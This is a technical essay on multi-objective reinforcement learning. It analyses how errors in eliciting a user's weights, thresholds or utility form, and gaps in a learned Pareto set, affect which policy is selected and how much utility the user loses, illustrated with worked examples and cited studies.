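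Suppose there are three objectives and the basis policies have value vectors (1, 0, 0), (1, 1, 0) and (1, 0, x), where x is tiny. The user's weight on the third objective shows up only in the comparison of the first and third policies, where it is multiplied by x. With x = 0.01, an error of 0.05 in the estimated ratio of the third policy's value to the first's becomes an error of 5 in the third weight (relative to the first). The usual proof bounds the loss by the length of the weight error times the length of the longest value vector, so its bound is useless here.

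The user loses little utility, though. The method picked the third policy because no other policy goes further in that direction, so every policy has at most 0.01 on the third objective. A weight error of 5 therefore changes the utility of any policy by at most 0.05, which is no more than the error in the answer that caused the weight error.

Shao and colleagues use this observation in their proof. They set a cutoff and ignore the directions in which no policy's value exceeds it, which adds a loss proportional to the cutoff. In the remaining directions, the error grows with t divided by the square of the cutoff. If t is 10⁻⁶, for example, a cutoff of 0.01 makes both amounts 0.01, up to constants. In general, balancing the two makes both the cutoff and the loss proportional to the cube root of t.

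The number of comparisons grows only as k log(k/t), where k is the number of objectives and t is the smallest difference the user can discern. A user who can discern differences 1,000 times smaller needs about ten more questions per ratio, but the guaranteed loss falls only by a factor of ten because it scales with the cube root of t. If t is 0.001, the guarantee allows a loss of the order of 0.1, a hundred times t. Shao and colleagues leave open whether the cube root is the best possible rate.

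The large constants are a further limitation. In the version of the theorem that needs no tuning, the bound on the loss includes the factor (√k + 1)^(d + 14/3), where k is the number of objectives and d is the number of basis policies. With five of each, this is about 85,000. Setting the cutoff in advance replaces this factor with k^(13/6), about 33. The right cutoff depends on t, which one can estimate by comparing the benchmark with slightly diluted versions of itself until the user sees no difference.

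### When the objectives are learned too

Shao and colleagues take the returns on each objective as known, but other methods learn the objectives from people's comparisons. In *Preference-based Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Mu, Luan and Jia (2025) ask a teacher which of two stretches of behaviour is better under a given set of weights. They fit a reward model to the answers and train policies on it with a standard algorithm. They prove that this is equivalent to learning the optimal policies if the learned rewards match the teacher's preferences perfectly, so the theorem does not cover errors in those rewards.

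In *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026) show an expert two trajectories (records of the states and actions in a run) without any weights. The expert answers that the first is better, the second is better, they are equivalent, or they are incomparable. Researchers commonly discard pairs that an expert can't rank. Drago and colleagues keep them, because an expert who can't choose between a fast run and a safe one reveals that the two objectives conflict.

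The model gives each trajectory a hidden utility on each objective. When two trajectories are compared, the probability of each answer depends on the sum and spread of their utility differences across objectives. A large sum makes a clear preference likely, and a large spread makes "incomparable" likely. Any change to the hidden utilities that preserves both the sum and the spread leaves these probabilities unchanged, so no amount of data can rule it out.

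The sum is the utility at equal weights, up to a constant factor, and the data do identify it. So the policy that is best at equal weights under the learned objectives is also best at equal weights under the true ones. For other weights, the policy that is best under the learned objectives may be the best one for different true weights. The true weights in effect are

equal weights + c × (rotated version of the requested weights' deviation from equal weights)

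The factor c arises because the data can't separate strong conflicts from a strong sensitivity to conflict. Drago and colleagues set the sensitivity to a value at least as high as the true one, so c is at most 1 and the learned conflicts may be too weak.

With two objectives, the only possible "rotation" is swapping them. If c is 0.5 and the five policies are available, a user who requests w₁ = 0.9 gets the best policy for 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7, which is D, and loses 0.5 compared with E. Every request maps to a weight between 0.25 and 0.75, so no user gets A or E. If the objectives are also swapped, the same request gives w₁ = 0.3 and policy B, and the loss is 4.5. An engineer would probably notice the swap by watching the robot, but the shrinkage is harder to see.

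With three or more objectives, there are infinitely many rotations, and most of them blend the objectives. The effective weights may even become negative. Drago and colleagues prove that this can't happen if the requested weights lie within 1/√(d(d − 1)) of equal weights, where d is the number of objectives. Policies selected in that region are Pareto optimal for the true objectives. The region's radius is 0.41 for three objectives, 0.29 for four and 0.11 for ten.

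Outside the region, Drago and colleagues have a guarantee only for three objectives, and it weakens as the weights move away from equal. At the extreme, where all the weight is on one learned objective and c is 1, another policy may beat the selected one on all three objectives at once, but not by more than a quarter of the widest objective's range on each. They describe their identifiability results as vacuous beyond three objectives.

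Even where the theorem applies, a Pareto-optimal policy can have a large selection loss. For example, rotating three objectives by 120 degrees turns requested weights of (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) into (0.2, 0.6, 0.2). The resulting policy is on the front, as the theorem requires, but it suits a user who cares most about the second objective rather than the first.

### Wrong weights in generalized policy improvement

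The bound for generalized policy improvement assumes that the agent receives the user's true weights. Suppose it receives ŵ instead. Let v be the best achievable value vector at the true weights w, and v_agent the value vector that the agent delivers. Then

w·(v − v_agent) = ŵ·(v − v_agent) + (w − ŵ)·(v − v_agent)

The original bound covers the first term on the right, with the distance measured from ŵ to the nearest trained weights. The second term is at most the distance between w and ŵ times the distance between the value vectors, which can't exceed 2r_max/(1 − γ). So wrong weights add at most

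2 r_max ‖w − ŵ‖ / (1 − γ)

With γ = 0.9, r_max = 1 and perfectly trained policies, a distance of 0.1 to the nearest trained weights gave a loss bound of 2.0. An error of 0.1 in the elicited weights adds another 2.0, raising the bound to 4.0, or 40% of the largest possible return. Training more policies can remove the part of the bound that comes from the distance, but not the part that comes from the elicitation error.

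The new term is as loose as the old one, and for the same reason. If the two value vectors are only as far apart as C and D (3.6), a weight error of 0.1 adds at most 0.36.

### Errors that more answers do not remove

Some elicitation errors, such as those from noisy answers, shrink as the user answers more questions because the noise averages out. Drago and colleagues bound the mismatch between the expert's true pattern of answers and the learned one. Their bound falls with the square root of the number of comparisons, so halving it takes four times as many. They don't translate this mismatch in predicted answers into a loss for the user.

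An error from the wrong functional form stays. Let ū be the function closest to u among those that the elicitation method can represent. The error of û is then at most the distance from û to ū plus the distance from ū to u. More answers reduce the first distance and leave the second alone. The same split appears in Drago and colleagues' bound, which gains a fixed term if the expert's answers don't follow the assumed model. (A second fixed term arises because the fitting procedure may stop at a solution that is only locally best. For two objectives, they give a procedure that avoids this.)

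Take the user who adds the two returns and deducts 4 for every unit by which the safety return is below 7. This user values C at 14, B at 13, A at 10, D at 1 and E at −18. A linear utility ranks C above B only if w₁ is above 0.4, and A above D only if w₁ is below 0.4, so no weight reproduces both of this user's preferences. If the questions mostly compare A with D, the fitted weight may fall below 0.4, and the user gets B and loses 1. If they mostly compare B with C, the user gets C and loses nothing. Repeating the same questions a thousand times makes the fit more precise but does not change which policy it selects.

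A user who consistently prefers C to B and A to D doesn't have a linear utility. Whoever runs the elicitation can repeat the two questions to check whether the contradiction was just noise.

In worse cases, a utility of the wrong form can never select the right policy. Suppose the learned set consists of A, E and a policy with returns (4, 4), and the user cares only about the worse return. The third policy is worth 4 to this user and the others are worth 0. But a linear utility gives the third policy at most 4 and always gives either A or E at least 5, so the user loses 4 whatever the elicited weight.

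The assumed form of the utility can also be wrong about risk. Shao and colleagues argue that people can't judge a policy from a table of states and actions, so they show users a few example runs with probabilities, chosen so that the average return exactly matches the policy's. In one example, a road route to the airport takes 40 minutes nine times out of ten and three hours otherwise, while the subway always takes an hour. The road averages 54 minutes, so a user with a linear utility who cares only about time picks the road. Someone with a flight to catch may well pick the subway. A method that assumes linearity would have to fit that choice with a weight on something else, perhaps a dislike of traffic, and the mistaken weight would carry over to other trips.

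However, a utility of the wrong form is often harmless. When all five policies are present, the user who cares only about the worse return wants C, and a linear utility with equal weights also selects C. *Supporting multiattribute decisions in scenario planning using a simple method* (Goodwin, 2019) reports a rule of thumb from *SMARTS and SMARTER* (Edwards and Barron, 1994) that a straight line can replace a curved value function if the curve is at most twice as steep at one end of the scale as at the other. For the user with the deduction of 4, safety is worth five times as much per unit below 7 as above it, which exceeds this limit. If the deduction were only 1, the ratio would be 2 to 1. The user would then value C at 14, B at 13, A and D at 10 and E at 3, and a linear utility with w₁ just above 0.4 would rank the policies correctly except for the tie between A and D.

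### How much wrong weights cost

Decision analysts have studied wrong weights for decades, because exact weights are tedious to elicit. Goodwin calculates that comparing four strategies on four attributes in four scenarios with SMART, a standard scoring method, requires 64 scores and 4 weights. Edwards and Barron argued for "heroic approximation", the idea that a crude model with easy questions may work better than a precise model with hard ones, because people answer the easy questions more reliably.

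One such approximation asks the user only to rank the attributes and converts the ranking into weights. With n attributes, the rank order centroid formula gives the attribute in position i the weight

wᵢ = (1/n) × (1/i + 1/(i + 1) + … + 1/n)

For two attributes, this is 0.75 and 0.25. The formula gives the average of all weight vectors that agree with the ranking.

Suppose a user choosing among the five policies reveals only that safety matters more, so w₁ is between 0 and 0.5. The selection phase uses the centroid weight, 0.25, and picks B. If every value of w₁ in that range is equally likely, B is the best choice only 40% of the time, but the average loss is 0.25, about 3% of the average best utility of 8.0. Ignoring the ranking and using equal weights gives C, with an average loss of 1.0. The loss can stay small even when the choice is often wrong, because a policy chosen by mistake usually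 has nearly as much utility as the best one.

Barron and Barrett (1996), in *Decision Quality Using Ranked Attribute Weights*, tested three formulas that turn a ranking of attributes into approximate weights. They found all three "surprisingly efficacious" at identifying the best alternative, with the centroid formula the most accurate. Sarabando and Dias (2009), in *Multiattribute Choice With Ordinal Information*, describe the design of such tests. A computer generates random problems with known "true" weights, then measures how often the approximate weights pick the truly best alternative and how much value they lose on average when they don't. Sarabando and Dias ran a similar study with up to 15 criteria and 50 alternatives.

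Goodwin went further and replaced the options' scores with ranks as well. In 250,000 simulated decisions, this method compared well with SMART, both in how often the two agreed and in how much utility was lost. It did better than Edwards and Barron's SMARTER, a more complicated approximation, on large problems and almost as well on smaller ones.

These simulations probably understate the loss from weight errors on a learned set. Sarabando and Dias draw each alternative's score on each criterion independently, so some alternatives are good on most criteria and are best under most weights. On a Pareto front with two objectives, every policy that is better on one objective is worse on the other, so no policy can win by being better on both. Goodwin cites simulations by Fasolo and colleagues in which weighting only one or two attributes was enough, but only when scores were positively related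 across attributes.

The centroid formula also does well partly because the simulations draw the true weights evenly from all those that agree with the ranking. The centroid is the average of those weights, and utility is linear in the weights, so the policy that is best at the centroid has the highest average utility. This is why B was the best single choice above. Real users' weights may not be spread so evenly. *An Empirical Comparison of Rank-Based Surrogate Weights in Additive Multiattribute Decision Analysis* compares eight formulas with a large sample of weights elicited from real people, and a different formula, sum reciprocal, comes closest on average. However, the paper mainly measures the distance between weight vectors, so the ranking of formulas by loss could differ.

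Weights that look exact also contain errors. *Attribute weighting methods and decision quality in the presence of response error* simulates judgments that are right on average but contain random error. Weights built from judged ratios between attributes do better than rank-based weights at some levels of error, so asking for more than a ranking can help even if the answers are noisy.

Evidence from reinforcement learning is scarcer. *Towards Pareto-Optimal Tool-Integrated Agents with Pareto Ranking Policy Optimization* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2026) trains language models that can call tools such as a Python interpreter, with one reward for correct answers and another for using few tool calls. The paper repeats the training with five pairs of reward weights and tests the resulting models on MATH500, which has 500 maths problems, and Natural Questions, a question-answering dataset.

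| Weight on accuracy | MATH500 accuracy (%) | Tool calls | Natural Questions accuracy (%) | Tool calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 71.5 | 0.6 | 41.3 | 0.6 |
| 0.4 | 78.2 | 0.8 | 47.5 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 79.2 | 0.9 | 47.6 | 0.8 |
| 0.6 | 80.0 | 0.9 | 48.0 | 0.9 |
| 0.8 | 78.7 | 1.1 | 47.6 | 1.0 |

Accuracy hardly changes between weights of 0.4 and 0.8. On 500 problems, the standard error of an accuracy near 80% is about 1.8 points, so these differences could be due to chance. At a weight of 0.2, accuracy drops by about seven points on MATH500 and six on Natural Questions. Li and colleagues conclude that the method is robust to the choice of weights, which is true in the middle of the range but not at 0.2.

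Their experiment retrains the model at each weight instead of selecting from a fixed set, so it mixes the effect of the weight with the randomness of training. The method also limits the influence of the weights, because its second stage ranks attempts by which ones dominate others and uses the weights only to order attempts of the same rank.

When the five models are treated as a learned set from which any user can choose, the model trained at 0.8 is a worse choice on MATH500 than the one trained at 0.6 for every user, even one whose true weight on accuracy is 0.8, because it is less accurate and makes more tool calls. The model trained at 0.6 is the best choice for every user who values saving one tool call at less than about 18 points of accuracy, though the true limit could be as low as 8 because the published tool counts have only one decimal. For those users, even a large error in the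 elicited value of a tool call causes no loss, as long as the estimate stays below the same limit.

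## When a small elicitation error selects a distant policy

A tiny error in the elicited weights can change the selected policy to one with very different returns. The user's loss from this change depends mostly on the form of the true utility. If the true utility is linear, the loss is small even when the two policies' returns are far apart, but if it includes a pass mark for safety, the user can lose nearly all of the utility.

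### The flip condition and the margin

Take two policies, P and Q, where Q's task return is higher by g and its safety return is lower by s. Q's linear utility minus P's is

w₁g − (1 − w₁)s = (g + s) × (w₁ − s/(g + s))

So P is better when w₁ is below s/(g + s), and Q is better when it is above. An error in w₁ changes which one is selected exactly when this switch point lies between the true and elicited weights. For C and D, g is 2 and s is 3, so the switch point is 0.6, the corner weight at which they tie.

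With any number of objectives, the choice between P and Q flips when w·(v_P − v_Q) and ŵ·(v_P − v_Q) have opposite signs. If ŵ·(v_P − v_Q) is zero, the policies tie and the choice depends on how the selection phase breaks ties.

The margin is the smallest weight change that changes which policy is selected. With two objectives, it is the distance from the elicited w₁ to the nearest switch point between the selected policy and any other learned policy. With all five policies and an elicited w₁ of 0.5, the selection phase picks C with a margin of 0.1. If C is missing and the elicited w₁ is 0.49, it picks B with a margin of 0.01.

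For more objectives, let d be the value vector of the selected policy minus that of another policy. Weights always sum to 1, so an equal change in every weight is impossible, and only the differences between the entries of d matter. Let d′ be d with the average of its entries subtracted from each entry. The shortest weight change that produces a tie has length

ŵ·d / ‖d′‖

Suppose ŵ is (0.3, 0.4, 0.3) and d is (3, −1, −1). The selected policy leads by 0.2, and the formula gives 0.06. Moving the weights to (0.25, 0.425, 0.325) produces the tie. The margin is the smallest such length over all the other policies. (If a tie would need a negative weight, the true margin is larger than the formula's.)

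An engineer can do the calculation using only the elicited weights and the reported value vectors, without knowing the true utility. If the elicitation error is smaller than the margin and the reported values are exact, the selection loss is zero.

Mu and colleagues assume a positive margin everywhere, meaning that the best policy for any weight vector stays best for all weights within some distance ε of it. Taken literally, this fails at every corner weight. At w₁ = 0.6, for example, the best policy changes from C just below that weight to D just above it. The assumption is reasonable for weights well inside the range where one policy is best.

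### A long jump with a small loss

If C is removed from the five policies, B is the best learned policy for w₁ between 0.2 and 0.5, and D is the best between 0.5 and 0.8. Moving w₁ from 0.49 to 0.51 then switches the selection from B, with returns (4, 9), to D, with returns (9, 4). Each objective changes by 5, half of its range. But if the true w₁ is 0.49, B has utility 6.55 and D has utility 6.45, so selecting D loses the user only 0.10.

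By the first formula, the loss from a flip is g + s, the total change in the two returns, times the distance from the true weight to the switch point. The two policies are equally good at the switch point, so a user whose true weight is close to it loses little from a flip. The earlier bound, the weight error times the difference between the two policies, is 10 × 0.02 = 0.2 here. With the same error, even the longest jump in the example, from A to E, could cause a loss of at most 20 × 0.02 = 0.4.

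If no return is negative, the loss as a share of the best utility is also limited. Replacing the elicited weights with the true ones multiplies each policy's utility by a factor between the smallest and largest of the ratios wᵢ/ŵᵢ. The selected policy therefore achieves at least a fraction of the best utility equal to the smallest ratio divided by the largest. For 0.49 and 0.51, this limits the loss to 8%, and the actual loss is 1.5%. The limit gets much weaker when a true weight is close to zero. If the true w₁ is 0.01 and the elicited w₁ is 0.03, it guarantees only about a third of the best utility.

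These limits are compatible with a robotics theorem in which the loss is unbounded. In *Do we use the Right Measure?*, Wilde and Alonso-Mora (2023) study robots that learn how much a person cares about features of a trajectory, such as its length. They prove that the lost reward has no upper bound, even when the learned weights point in almost exactly the same direction as the person's. Their theorem covers all possible planning problems, including ones whose trajectories differ by arbitrarily large amounts, whereas a given learned set has finite returns, so the loss there is limited. If all the returns in the example were multiplied by 1,000, the flip from B to D would lose 100 instead of 0.10, which is still 1.5% of the best utility.

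### Fronts with dents

The earlier learned set contains only A, E and a policy M with returns (4, 4). No linear utility selects M, so the selection jumps from A to E as w₁ passes 0.5, and each objective changes by 10.

A user with a linear utility and a true w₁ of 0.49 loses 0.2 if the selection phase picks E, because A is worth 5.1 and E is worth 4.9. The user whose utility is min(v₁, v₂) still loses 4, but not because of the flip, since A and E are both worth 0 to them.

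M sits in a dent in the front, below the straight line between two other policies. Even without a dent, the shape of the front affects how far the choice can jump. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning Using Routed Ensembles and Trajectory Attribution* (Zhang, Xiong and Zhang, 2026) describes three cases for two objectives. If the objectives are aligned, one policy is best for all weights and the choice never changes. If the front is a straight line, the two policies at its ends are enough for all linear users, and the choice jumps from one end to the other at a single weight. If the front bulges outwards, policies in between are best for some weights, so the jumps are shorter.

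Parisi, Blank and colleagues, in *Local-utopia Policy Selection for Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, give an example with three policies on a straight line, (1, 0), (0.8, 0.2) and (0, 1). With equal weights, all three have a weighted sum of 0.5, so the margin is zero and any change in the weights selects the first or the last. They write instead that equal weights already select one of those two.

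Another test used a weighted sum to select from a front of 333 points for managing a water reservoir with three objectives. The 280 weight vectors tried selected only 43 of the points, and 60 of the vectors selected the same one. The front has no dents that would explain this concentration. Where a front bends sharply, one policy is best for a wide range of weights, and its margin over the others can be large. Where the front is nearly flat, a small change in the weights moves the selection past many policies.

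Their alternative scales each objective to run from 0 to 1, lets the user name a desired return on each, and selects the closest point on the front. With 280 targets, it selected 121 points. It can also reach policies in dents in the front. In the example with M, a user who asks for (5, 5) gets M, which is 1.4 away, while A and E are 7.1 away.

Sparsity, a common metric, measures the size of the gaps in a learned set. De las Heras Molins and colleagues define it by sorting the returns on each objective, adding up the squared gaps between neighbours over all objectives, and dividing by the number of policies minus one. The five policies have a sparsity of 15, and removing C raises it to 28. But sparsity doesn't measure whether a linear utility would ever select a policy. A and E alone have a sparsity of 200, and adding M reduces it to 52, although no user with a linear utility would choose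 differently.

### Thresholds

Suppose a user's utility is the task return v₁ if the safety return v₂ is at least t, and 0 otherwise. All five policies are available. If the true t is 4.5 but the elicited t is 4.0, the selection phase picks D, which has a task return of 9 and a safety return of 4. D fails the true threshold, so its true utility is 0, while C's is 7, and the user loses 7.

With the reverse error, the selection phase rejects D and picks C. The user gets 7 instead of 9 and loses 2.

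The same asymmetry appears at the switch points 0 and 7. It reverses at 9, because only A meets a threshold above 9, and A's task return of 0 makes it worth no more than a policy that misses the threshold. The losses in the table don't depend on the size of the error, as long as the error crosses only one switch point.

| Threshold at which the choice switches | Policies | Loss if the elicited t is too low | Loss if it is too high |
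|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | E and D | 9 | 1 |
| 4 | D and C | 7 | 2 |
| 7 | C and B | 4 | 3 |
| 9 | B and A | 0 | 4 |

For a linear utility, the two policies are equally good at the switch point, and the loss grows gradually from zero as the true weight moves away from it. For a threshold utility, the higher-return policy is better until its safety return falls below the threshold, when it becomes worthless and the loss jumps. An error in the reported values has the same effect. If t is exactly 4.0 and D's true safety return is 3.9, not the reported 4.0, the user loses 7 even if the elicitation is perfect.

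Some tasks have a threshold in the reward itself. *GraphAllocBench* (2026), a benchmark for policies that take the user's preferences as an input, includes an objective that gives no reward until the agent produces more than five units of a good. The agent should either produce well above five units or put no resources into the good, but it often produced too little, using up resources for no reward. The paper reports that sharp reward functions can put large jumps between neighbouring points on the front, which are hard to predict from a smoothly changing preference input. A network trained on such a front may therefore produce a poor compromise near a switch point instead of one of the two good policies.

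### Strict priorities

A lexicographic preference ranks policies by one objective and uses the next only to break ties. If safety comes first, the user gets A, because no amount of task return can compensate for any loss of safety. Two policies with nearly the same safety return can have very different task returns, and an error of any size in the reported safety returns can change which one is selected.

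*Urban Driving with Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) uses a softer rule that caps each objective at its threshold, then compares the capped values in order of priority. With safety first and a threshold of 4, D and C both count as 4 on safety, so the rule selects D for its higher task return. With a threshold of 4.5, it selects C. The choice flips at the same point as with the all-or-nothing utility. But if no policy reaches the threshold, the capped rule selects the safest, whereas the all-or-nothing utility rates them all at 0.

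Learning policies for such preferences is also harder. Tercan and Prabhu (2024), in *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, note that earlier methods were heuristics without guarantees. The Bellman equation, which relates the value of a state to the values of the states that follow it and underlies most reinforcement learning, does not apply to them. Some of these methods could not reach the goal.

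Approximating a strict priority with a large weight works only if the designers know how much the other objectives can vary. *Steering Generative Robot Policies with Lexicographic Preferences* (Jia and How, 2026) gives the example of a delivery robot that should stay off lawns, unless that means crossing a kerb it can't climb. Suppose the penalty is 100 for crossing a kerb and 1 for each metre of lawn. Minimizing the total penalty keeps the robot off the kerb if the alternative is 30 metres of lawn, but sends it over the kerb if the alternative is 120 metres.

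Jia and How select among candidate trajectories one objective at a time, keeping every candidate whose cost is within a tolerance of the lowest and passing the survivors to the next objective. The tolerance stops small, noisy differences in cost from deciding the choice, but it creates a new switch point where a candidate's cost exceeds the lowest by exactly the tolerance. With safety first and a tolerance of 3, A, B and C survive and the method selects C. With a tolerance of 2.9, C drops out and the method selects B, which has 3 less task return and 2 more safety than C.

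They also compared fixed weights with their own steering method, which adjusts the correction to the current cost of the higher-priority objective. In a controlled test with a robot arm, both reached similar best performance, but the steering method did so over a much wider range of settings. The best fixed weight also changed with the strength of the steering.

### Which utilities keep the loss small

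The 2δ bound on the selection loss holds however distant the two policies are. Selecting a distant policy can therefore cause a large selection loss only if the elicited utility is far off for some policy in the learned set. This leaves open whether a small error in what the user was asked about, such as a weight or a threshold, produces only a small error in the utility.

If changing the elicited number by one unit changes the utility of any learned policy by at most K, then an error of size e makes δ at most Ke and the selection loss at most 2Ke. For a linear utility on the five policies, a one-unit change in w₁ changes a policy's utility by the difference between its two returns, which is at most 10, so K is 10. The same K holds for the weighted minimum, min(w₁v₁, w₂v₂), which can also select policies in dents. A hard threshold has no finite K. In the example with t at 4.0 instead of 4.5,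 an error of only 0.5 in the threshold puts D's utility off by 9.

A gradual penalty restores the limit on the loss. Suppose the user deducts 5 from the task return for every unit by which safety is below t. With a true t of 4.5, D is worth 6.5 and C is worth 7. If the elicited t is 4.0, the user gets D and loses 0.5 instead of 7. If the true t is 4.0 and the elicited t is 4.5, the user gets C, worth 7, when D is worth 9, and still loses 2. The loss is at most 5 times the error in t, which is 2.5 here. With a penalty of 50 per unit, the limit would be 25, which is too high to protect the user in practice.

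Linear utilities and gradual penalties therefore keep the loss small at a flip if their slopes are moderate. Hard thresholds and strict priorities don't.

### Weight errors in robot tasks

Wilde and Alonso-Mora show that the weight error predicts the loss poorly, even for linear utilities. In their first example, a vehicle trades path length against jerk, a measure of discomfort. The user weights both equally, and two estimates, (0.4, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.4), are equally far off. The best path has a reward of −5.84, and the first estimate loses 0.08 while the second loses 0.52. When the goal is moved, the first estimate loses 0.17 and the second loses nothing.

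Switch points depend on the available trajectories, so the same error may cross a switch point in one task and not in another. An elicitation that worked well in one environment can cause a loss in another, even if the user's preferences stay the same.

They then ran simulations in three settings: the vehicle with a third feature for its closeness to people, a driving simulator with four features, and a robot arm that serves drinks, with eight features. For each of 1,000 combinations of user and task, they used 100 random weight vectors as estimates of the user's weights and measured the correlation between how closely an estimate aligned with the user's weights and the reward collected with that estimate. The average correlation was between 0.41 and 0.45 in the three settings, and individual correlations ranged from −0.39 to 0.96.

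Few of those random vectors would have been close to the user's weights, so the results are better evidence about large errors than about the small ones that matter near a switch point. They do show that the distance between weight vectors is a poor proxy for the loss. *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback* (2021), an earlier paper on preferences for robot behavior, notes that weights that don't match the user's can still lead to the optimal trajectory. It also measures the reward collected as a fraction of the best possible, but cautions that this figure holds only for the scenarios tested.

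A small average error in the utility doesn't guarantee a small loss either. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang et al., 2025) shows that a learned reward function with a low error on its training data can still produce a policy with a large loss. Suppose w₁ is 0.5 and the elicited utility is exact for four of the five policies, but gives E a value of 11 instead of 5. The average error is 1.2, but the user gets E and loses 2. The 2δ bound avoids this problem because δ is the largest error.

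### Neighbours on the exact front

How far a flip can go also depends on which policies lie between the two. Li, Ju and Shroff (2024), in *How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?*, analyse problems with finitely many states and actions, discounted rewards, some chance of starting in every state, and policies that can choose actions at random. The achievable value vectors then form a convex polytope, a solid with flat faces, and each of its vertices belongs to a deterministic policy. With two objectives, the front is a chain of straight lines between vertices, with no dents. M would not be on it, because a random policy could achieve (5, 5).

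They prove that, for almost all transition probabilities and rewards, the policies at two vertices joined by an edge choose different actions in just one state. This is because mixing two policies that differ in one state moves the returns along a straight line, whereas mixing policies that differ in several states almost always gives a curve.

The result makes the search for the front much easier. A problem with 8 states and 7 actions has about 5.8 million deterministic policies, but each policy has only 48 neighbours that differ from it in one state. In small problems with three objectives, the paper's algorithm found every face of the true front.

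A policy missing from the learned set also makes a flip larger. For example, the robot that passes through two rooms can choose task or safety in each. The vertices of its front are (8, 0) for task in both rooms, (6, 6) for task in the first and safety in the second, and (0, 8) for safety in both. As w₁ rises, the best policy changes in one room and then in the other. If the learned set lacks the (6, 6) policy, both rooms change at once at w₁ = 0.5. If a learned set has six policies spread evenly over a front with 61 vertices, each switch crosses 12 edges and can change the action in up to 12 states.

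However, neighbouring vertices can be far apart. If a problem has a single decision between (10, 0) and (0, 10), the two policies are neighbours, and switching between them changes each return by 10. No learning algorithm can reduce that change without randomising. The theorem also doesn't cover neural networks that control robots with continuous states.

When the best policy changes smoothly with the weights, there are no flips. *Sensitivity Analysis for Multivariate Optimal Sample Allocation* (Willems and Münnich, 2026) studies such a case in survey design, where statisticians decide how many people to sample from each group to estimate several quantities. Any set of positive weights has exactly one best allocation, and a small change in the weights moves it only slightly. The paper's method calculates the rate at which one objective trades against another at the selected point. In a learned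 set, the steps between neighbouring policies give the same information. Going from B to C gains 3 units of task return and loses 2 of safety, while going from C to D gains 2 and loses 3.

### Distance in behaviour

Policies with similar returns can behave very differently. Wilde and Alonso-Mora describe a robot planning a path around an obstacle. The robot takes the tightest detour on one side over a range of weights, then switches to the other side once the weight on path length is high enough. At the switch, the two paths are equally good for the user, but a person standing on one side of the obstacle would notice which path the robot took.

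If the objectives include everything the user cares about, this difference causes no loss. It can still matter, because a safety test of one policy may not apply to the other, and people who work near the robot may rely on what it usually does.

One way to measure behaviour is by occupancy, which is how often a policy visits each state and takes each action there. Zhang and colleagues use it to define a conflict coefficient for a set of K policies. At each time step, they compare each policy's occupancy with the average over the set, using the χ² divergence, and take the largest value. The coefficient is 0 when all policies behave the same and can't exceed K − 1.

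For the two-room robot, the policy that chooses task in both rooms and the policy that chooses safety in both have a coefficient of 1, the maximum for two policies. Two policies that differ only in the second room also have a coefficient of 1, because they share no action there and the coefficient depends only on the step where the policies overlap least. It therefore can't distinguish a flip that changes one decision from a flip that changes two. Zhang and colleagues use the coefficient in a bound on learning across preferences that grows with the square root of 1 plus the coefficient, and they don't propose it as a measure of flips.

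They also measured how well mixtures of a few policies reproduce the behaviour of the best policy at each weight. In a small problem, the average mismatch fell from 0.186 with 3 policies to 0.0001 with 21. For a simulated hopping robot, it fell only from 0.443 with 3 policies to 0.231 with 15, so mixtures of even a fairly large set still missed much of the optimal behaviour.

*Navigating Trade-offs* (Osika, Zatarain-Salazar and colleagues, 2024) compared policies' distance in returns with their distance in behaviour. It grouped the policies once by returns and once by behaviour, representing each policy by the five states where its best and worst actions differ most in value. For 12 policies that drive a simulated car on a highway, the two groupings agreed barely better than chance.

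In one group of three fast policies with similar returns, two overtook readily, while the third always kept a long distance from the car in front. If a small weight change switched the choice from one of the first two to the third, the selected policy's value vector would barely change, but passengers and other drivers would see a different style of driving.

The evidence is limited to a dozen policies in one simulator. Five states are also a rough summary of a policy. The distance compares them position by position, so two policies with the same five states in a different order would count as different. Some of the disagreement between the groupings may come from the distance measure rather than differences in driving.

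## How a gap in the learned set and an error in the utility affect each other

A weight error changes the selected policy only if it moves the weights across a switch point, and the switch points depend on which policies the learning phase found. The bound on the total loss does not account for this, because it adds a term for the coverage gap to a term for the elicitation error. Each error can change how much loss the other causes. Experiments with people have shown part of one such effect, in which the range of returns in the set distorts the user's weights. The other effects follow from the definitions, and the closest published results concern related problems, such as training a single policy on a flawed reward.

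### A missing policy can make a weight error costly

In the earlier example without C, the true w₁ is 0.45 and the elicited w₁ is 0.55. The table compares this case with a correct elicitation and with a complete set:

| Learned set | Elicited w₁ = 0.45 | Elicited w₁ = 0.55 |
|---|---|---|
| All five policies | C, no loss | C, no loss |
| Without C | B, loses 0.25 | D, loses 0.75 |

The wrong weight alone costs nothing and the missing policy alone costs 0.25, but together they cost 0.75.

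With all five policies, no switch point lies between the two weights, but removing C creates one at 0.5. Going from B to D also changes the two returns by 10 in total, compared with 5 from B to C, so choosing the wrong policy loses twice as much utility at the same distance from the switch point.

A missing policy can also make a weight error harmless. If the true w₁ is 0.38 and the elicited w₁ is 0.42, the user gets C from the full set instead of B, a loss of 0.10. If C is missing from the learned set, the user gets B and loses nothing.

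*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) describes a similar dependence on the alternatives in policy-gradient training, which gradually makes high-reward outputs more likely. If a flawed reward function gives an output a wrong reward that is still below the average at the start of training, the output generally doesn't become more likely and the error does no harm. An exception can arise if the model represents the output much like one with a high reward. In the selection phase, the corresponding threshold is the highest elicited utility in the set. At an elicited w₁ of 0.55, D's elicited utility of 6.75 is 0.50 too high, but this does no harm while C is available, because C's is 7.00.

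### Adding policies can increase the loss

If the elicited utility is correct, adding a policy to the learned set never hurts the user, because the selection phase keeps its earlier choice unless the new policy is better. If the elicited utility is wrong, the selection phase can switch to a new policy that scores higher under that utility but is worse for the user.

Suppose the true w₁ is 0.45 and the elicited w₁ is 0.65. The table adds the policies in the order in which optimistic linear support found them earlier:

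| Learned set | Loss with the correct weight | Loss with the elicited weight |
|---|---|---|
| A, E | 1.50 | 2.50 |
| A, C, E | 0 | 0 |
| A, B, C, E | 0 | 0 |
| All five | 0 | 0.75 |

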